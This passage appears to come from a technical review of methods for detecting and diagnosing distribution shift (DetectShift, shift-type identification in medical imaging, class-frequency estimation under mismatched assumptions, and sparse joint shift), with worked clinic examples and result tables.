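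In simulations with 2,500 training and 2,500 test cases from each domain, the tests raised false alarms about 5% of the time and detected large shifts almost every time. A change in one factor did not trigger the test for the other factor in the same product. In a comparison that used smaller samples, DetectShift was about as sensitive as existing tests to shifts in P(X) and P(Y), and more sensitive to shifts in either conditional distribution.

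DetectShift also worked with many inputs. An earlier method by Webb and colleagues sorts cases into bins, and the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of inputs. When Maia Polo and colleagues added irrelevant inputs to a simulation, DetectShift detected a change in P(X) about as well with 400 inputs as the earlier method did with 4.

DetectShift was tested on two image collections and a set of food reviews, with label shift created by dividing the cases of each class unequally between source and target. It correctly found changes in every distribution except P(X|Y), because label shift leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. The existing tests it was compared with missed the change in P(Y|X).

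In a further experiment, the researchers used the diagnosis to choose a correction. The source was MNIST, and the targets mixed MNIST with up to 50% of USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. The tests found changes in P(X) and P(X|Y) but none in P(Y) or P(Y|X), so the researchers weighted the MNIST images by the density ratio. A logistic regression trained with these weights predicted the target labels better than an unweighted one. The improvement supports the diagnosis, but each data set had only about 310 test images, so the tests could have missed a small change in P(Y|X).

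### Identifying a shift from inputs alone

DetectShift requires labelled target cases, which many users do not have. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) proposed two kinds of test that need only inputs. An output test compares a model's probabilities in the source and the target, one class at a time. A feature test passes inputs from both domains through a neural network and compares the resulting features using the measure from kernel mean matching. These tests can detect a change but cannot identify which factor changed.

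Roschewitz and colleagues combine the tests to identify the type of shift as well. They consider three possibilities, which they call prevalence shift (label shift), covariate shift and a mixture of both. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Run both tests, and stop if neither finds a significant difference.
2. Estimate the target's class frequencies with a method for label shift.
3. Resample the source to match those frequencies, and repeat the feature test. If the difference has disappeared, report a prevalence shift.
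4. If the features still differ, repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixture. Otherwise, report a covariate shift.

They tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, drawing 200 samples for each setting. They simulated prevalence shifts by changing the mix of labels, and covariate shifts by changing the share of women, the mix of scanners or the mix of original data sets. Each comparison used a reference set of 1,000 to 2,000 source images or, for mammograms, 1,000 four-image exams.

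The feature tests and the output test detected different changes. With 1,000 target images, the feature tests found fewer than half of the prevalence shifts. The output test found fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women in the X-ray data, since patients' sex has little effect on how often a model predicts pneumonia. Features worked best when the network had learned them without labels, even from ordinary photographs. A network trained to make diagnoses tends to discard details irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as signs of which scanner took the image.

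The full procedure usually gave the right answer:

| Simulated shift | Target sample | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 images | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 images | 95% |
| Scanners or original data sets | 500 images, or 250 mammogram exams | 89% |
| Share of women | 500 images | Over 90% at all but one level |
| Prevalence and one of the others | 1,000 images | 85% |

For mixtures, the average ranged from 75% to 100%, depending on the images and the kind of shift.

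This is consistent with the clinic example. A different scanner leaves traces in its images that no mix of sick and healthy patients scanned on the old one could reproduce. The clinic's test results contain no such traces, so the procedure would report a prevalence shift even if the clinic had selected the patients by test result.

A verdict of "covariate shift" also does not establish that P(Y|X) is fixed. The procedure shows that a change in class frequencies cannot explain the change in the inputs, but it never tests P(Y|X). If the diagnoses came from biopsies, a new scanner would cause a conditional shift, yet the verdict would still be "covariate shift". Roschewitz and colleagues define prevalence shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed, but their frequency estimates and resampling require P(X|Y) to be fixed instead. Their simulated prevalence shifts meet this requirement exactly,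 but a real outbreak may not, because the patients may also differ in age or severity.

Concept shift is not among the possible answers, and it cannot be detected without labels if the images stay the same. Castro and colleagues trace such shifts in medical imaging to the annotation policy and the annotators' experience, neither of which affects the image. A hospital can monitor both directly by recording who labelled each image and under which guidelines.

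### Which shifts occur in practice

Several kinds of shift can explain the same inputs, so it helps to know which are common. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular data sets, using 86,000 model configurations, and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common. They argue that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift, and that conclusions about which algorithms work best may not hold when P(Y|X) changes.

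Liu and colleagues revised the paper until August 2025 and renamed it *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. The renamed version covers 60,000 configurations of methods, including distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to perform well on the worst of a range of possible distributions. It criticises the practice of developing robust algorithms from assumptions about shifts that nobody has checked against data.

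*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) suggests why tables and images differ. Tables often omit variables that affect the label, and the distribution of those variables can vary from place to place, as the season did in the flu example. In computer vision, changes in P(X) are more common because people label different kinds of images consistently. This reasoning applies to labels that people assign by looking at the image, but not to labels from biopsies. The paper studies 7,650 pairs of source and target places in three US data sets on income, mobility and public health insurance.

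The mix of shifts can change over time. Maia Polo and colleagues applied DetectShift to Brazilian credit data from August 2019 to May 2020, with 20,000 people per month. The label was whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt in the following three months. At first, most of the growing difference from the source was in P(X). From February 2020, when the label periods began to include the pandemic, a larger share was in P(Y) and P(Y|X). The researchers suggest that banks' relief measures, such as longer payment intervals, may be responsible. If so, the chance of falling behind had changed for people with the same financial history.

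Users often care less about the size of a shift than about its effect on a model. One way to divide a change in error is to go from source to target in two steps, through an intermediate domain with the target's inputs and the source's labelling rule. If R_m is the model's error in that domain,

R_t − R_s = (R_m − R_s) + (R_t − R_m).

The first bracket is the part due to the change in P(X), and the second is the part due to the change in P(Y|X). Importance weighting estimates R_m from source data, but estimating R_t requires target labels. If the target contains inputs that never occur in the source, R_m is undefined.

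The answer depends on the order of the steps and on the factorisation. For the rule "predict disease after a positive test", which has an error rate of 10% in the source, the changes in percentage points are:

| Order of the steps | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| P(X), then P(Y\|X) | +6.7, then −6.7 | +6.7, then 0 |
| P(Y\|X), then P(X) | 0, then 0 | 0, then +6.7 |
| P(Y), then P(X\|Y) | 0, then 0 | 0, then +6.7 |
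| Total | 0 | +6.7 |

The label shift does not change the error rate, but the first order splits the zero change into two large effects that cancel. The covariate shift raises the error rate by 6.7 points, and the choice of factorisation determines whether the whole increase is attributed to P(X) or to P(X|Y).

The finding about tabular data has the same limitation. A pure label shift also changes P(Y|X) if the classes overlap, so frequent changes in P(Y|X) do not show that definitions often change. They do show that it is risky to assume P(Y|X) is stable when using a model trained on a table from somewhere else.

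### Estimating class frequencies under the wrong assumption

González and colleagues measured how well methods perform under types of shift they were not designed for. They used Amazon reviews of books and electronics to test six methods, each of which estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. Each method used a logistic regression trained on 5,000 reviews.

Three of the methods are familiar from label shift: averaging the classifier's uncorrected probabilities, correcting its predictions with the confusion matrix, and the EM procedure of Saerens and colleagues. The table shows their average errors in percentage points. The ranges in the first row cover changes in both directions.

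| Difference between training and test reviews | Uncorrected average | Confusion matrix | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive reviews differs by 50 points | 16.0–16.2 | 8.6–8.9 | 2.4–2.9 |
| Share of books falls by 50 points | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Trained on books, tested on electronics | 5.5 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Trained on electronics, tested on books | 6.5 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Share of books falls by 50 points, and positive reviews rise from 50% to 75% | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

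In the three middle rows, half of the reviews are positive in both the training and test data. EM was the best of the six methods under label shift, but it was much worse than no correction when the products changed completely. New words in the reviews altered the classifier's probabilities, and EM's estimate counted this as a change in the share of positive reviews.

González and colleagues classify the last row as covariate shift too, but changing the share of positive reviews within each product category also changes P(Y|X) for ambiguous reviews. This explains why the uncorrected average did badly. When the classifier was trained only on electronics reviews and the positive share of book reviews rose to 75%, all six methods were wrong by 19 to 24 points.

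They also changed only part of one class, by adding or removing positive book reviews. The corrections became less accurate because the positive reviews now contained a different mix of products. The uncorrected estimates improved, but only because the classifier happened to recognise positive reviews of books more easily than those of electronics, which partly offset its usual error.

In the concept shift experiments, the number of stars that counted as positive varied. With equal numbers of reviews at each rating, raising the threshold from three stars to four lowers the true share of positive reviews from 60% to 40% without changing any review. All the methods became less accurate as the training and test thresholds moved apart. Here too, errors sometimes cancelled. A method that underestimates the share of positive reviews may be more accurate if its classifier still counts three-star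 reviews as positive after the threshold rises to four.

González and colleagues conclude that no general method can reliably identify the type of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues' later results are compatible with this conclusion, because their procedure chooses among three types of shift and they tested it only on those three.

### Sparse joint shift

When positive book reviews became more common, neither P(X|Y) nor P(Y|X) stayed fixed. Something else did, however. Among reviews with a given product category and label, the text had the same distribution as before. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, turned this kind of stability into a general assumption, sparse joint shift. The label and a few inputs X_I may change together in any way, but the remaining inputs X_R keep their distribution once the label and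 X_I are known:

P_s(X_R | X_I, Y) = P_t(X_R | X_I, Y).

Equivalently, the density ratio w(x,y) depends only on the label and the inputs in X_I. One example is a company that predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but customers in the same state who make the same choice, whether they stay or leave, have much the same characteristics as before.

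If X_I is empty, the shift is ordinary label shift. The assumption also includes covariate shifts in which only the distribution of X_I changes and the distribution of everything else given X_I stays the same. The user sets m, the maximum number of inputs that may shift, but does not have to know which ones shift.

An extra input shows how this can help the clinic. Suppose it also records fever, which occurs in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people, regardless of their test result. The two explanations for the rise in positive tests now make different predictions about the inputs:

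| | Positive tests | Fever among positives | Fever among negatives | Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 26% | 62% | 22% | 20% |
| Label shift | 50% | 74% | 26% | 50% |
| Selection by test result | 50% | 62% | 22% | 36% |

If 62% of patients with positive tests still have a fever, a pure label shift is unlikely, because it would make the figure 74%. With 200 such patients, the gap is more than three standard errors, and the clinic can detect it without any diagnoses.

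The clinic cannot yet conclude that it has selected patients by test result, because the disease might instead have spread to half the population while fever became less common, falling from 80% to 67% among the sick and from 20% to 17% among the healthy. That would produce exactly the same combinations of test results and fever. Both explanations are sparse joint shifts with one shifted input, which is the test if the clinic selected patients and fever if the disease spread.

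A third input could separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues prove that the target's joint distribution is uniquely determined if, for any two competing explanations, the inputs that neither treats as shifted still distinguish the labels. Formally, the distributions of these inputs for the different labels must be linearly independent, as in the theorem for label shift. Two explanations with m shifted inputs each can involve 2m different inputs, so m must be less than half the total. A test and a fever reading are only two inputs, so even m = 1 is too many.

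Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SEES, looks for weights that depend on the label and at most m inputs, so that the weighted source inputs match the target inputs. For inputs with a few possible values, it tries different sets of m inputs and fits the weights for each set. For continuous inputs, it penalises weights that depend on many inputs. It then estimates the model's performance in the target by weighting the model's errors on labelled source cases, and reports the chosen inputs as an explanation. On data with natural shifts, SEES reduced the error of these estimates by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

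*A generalized approach to label shift* divides sparse joint shifts by whether only P(Z) changes, where Z is the set of shifted inputs. If so, P(Y|X) stays the same and the source model needs no correction. Otherwise, it is enough for the user to choose Z and apply the within-group correction described under label shift. In the paper's experiments, this correction also classified more accurately than methods for general sparse joint shift.

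The assumption suits a table in which a few columns have changed better than it suits photographs from a new scanner, which may alter every pixel. It also rules out some shifts that the data cannot reveal. When Chen and colleagues' conditions hold, an unchanged input distribution implies that nothing else has changed. If a clinic's doctors adopted a stricter definition of the disease but the input distribution stayed the same, the method would therefore estimate no change in performance.
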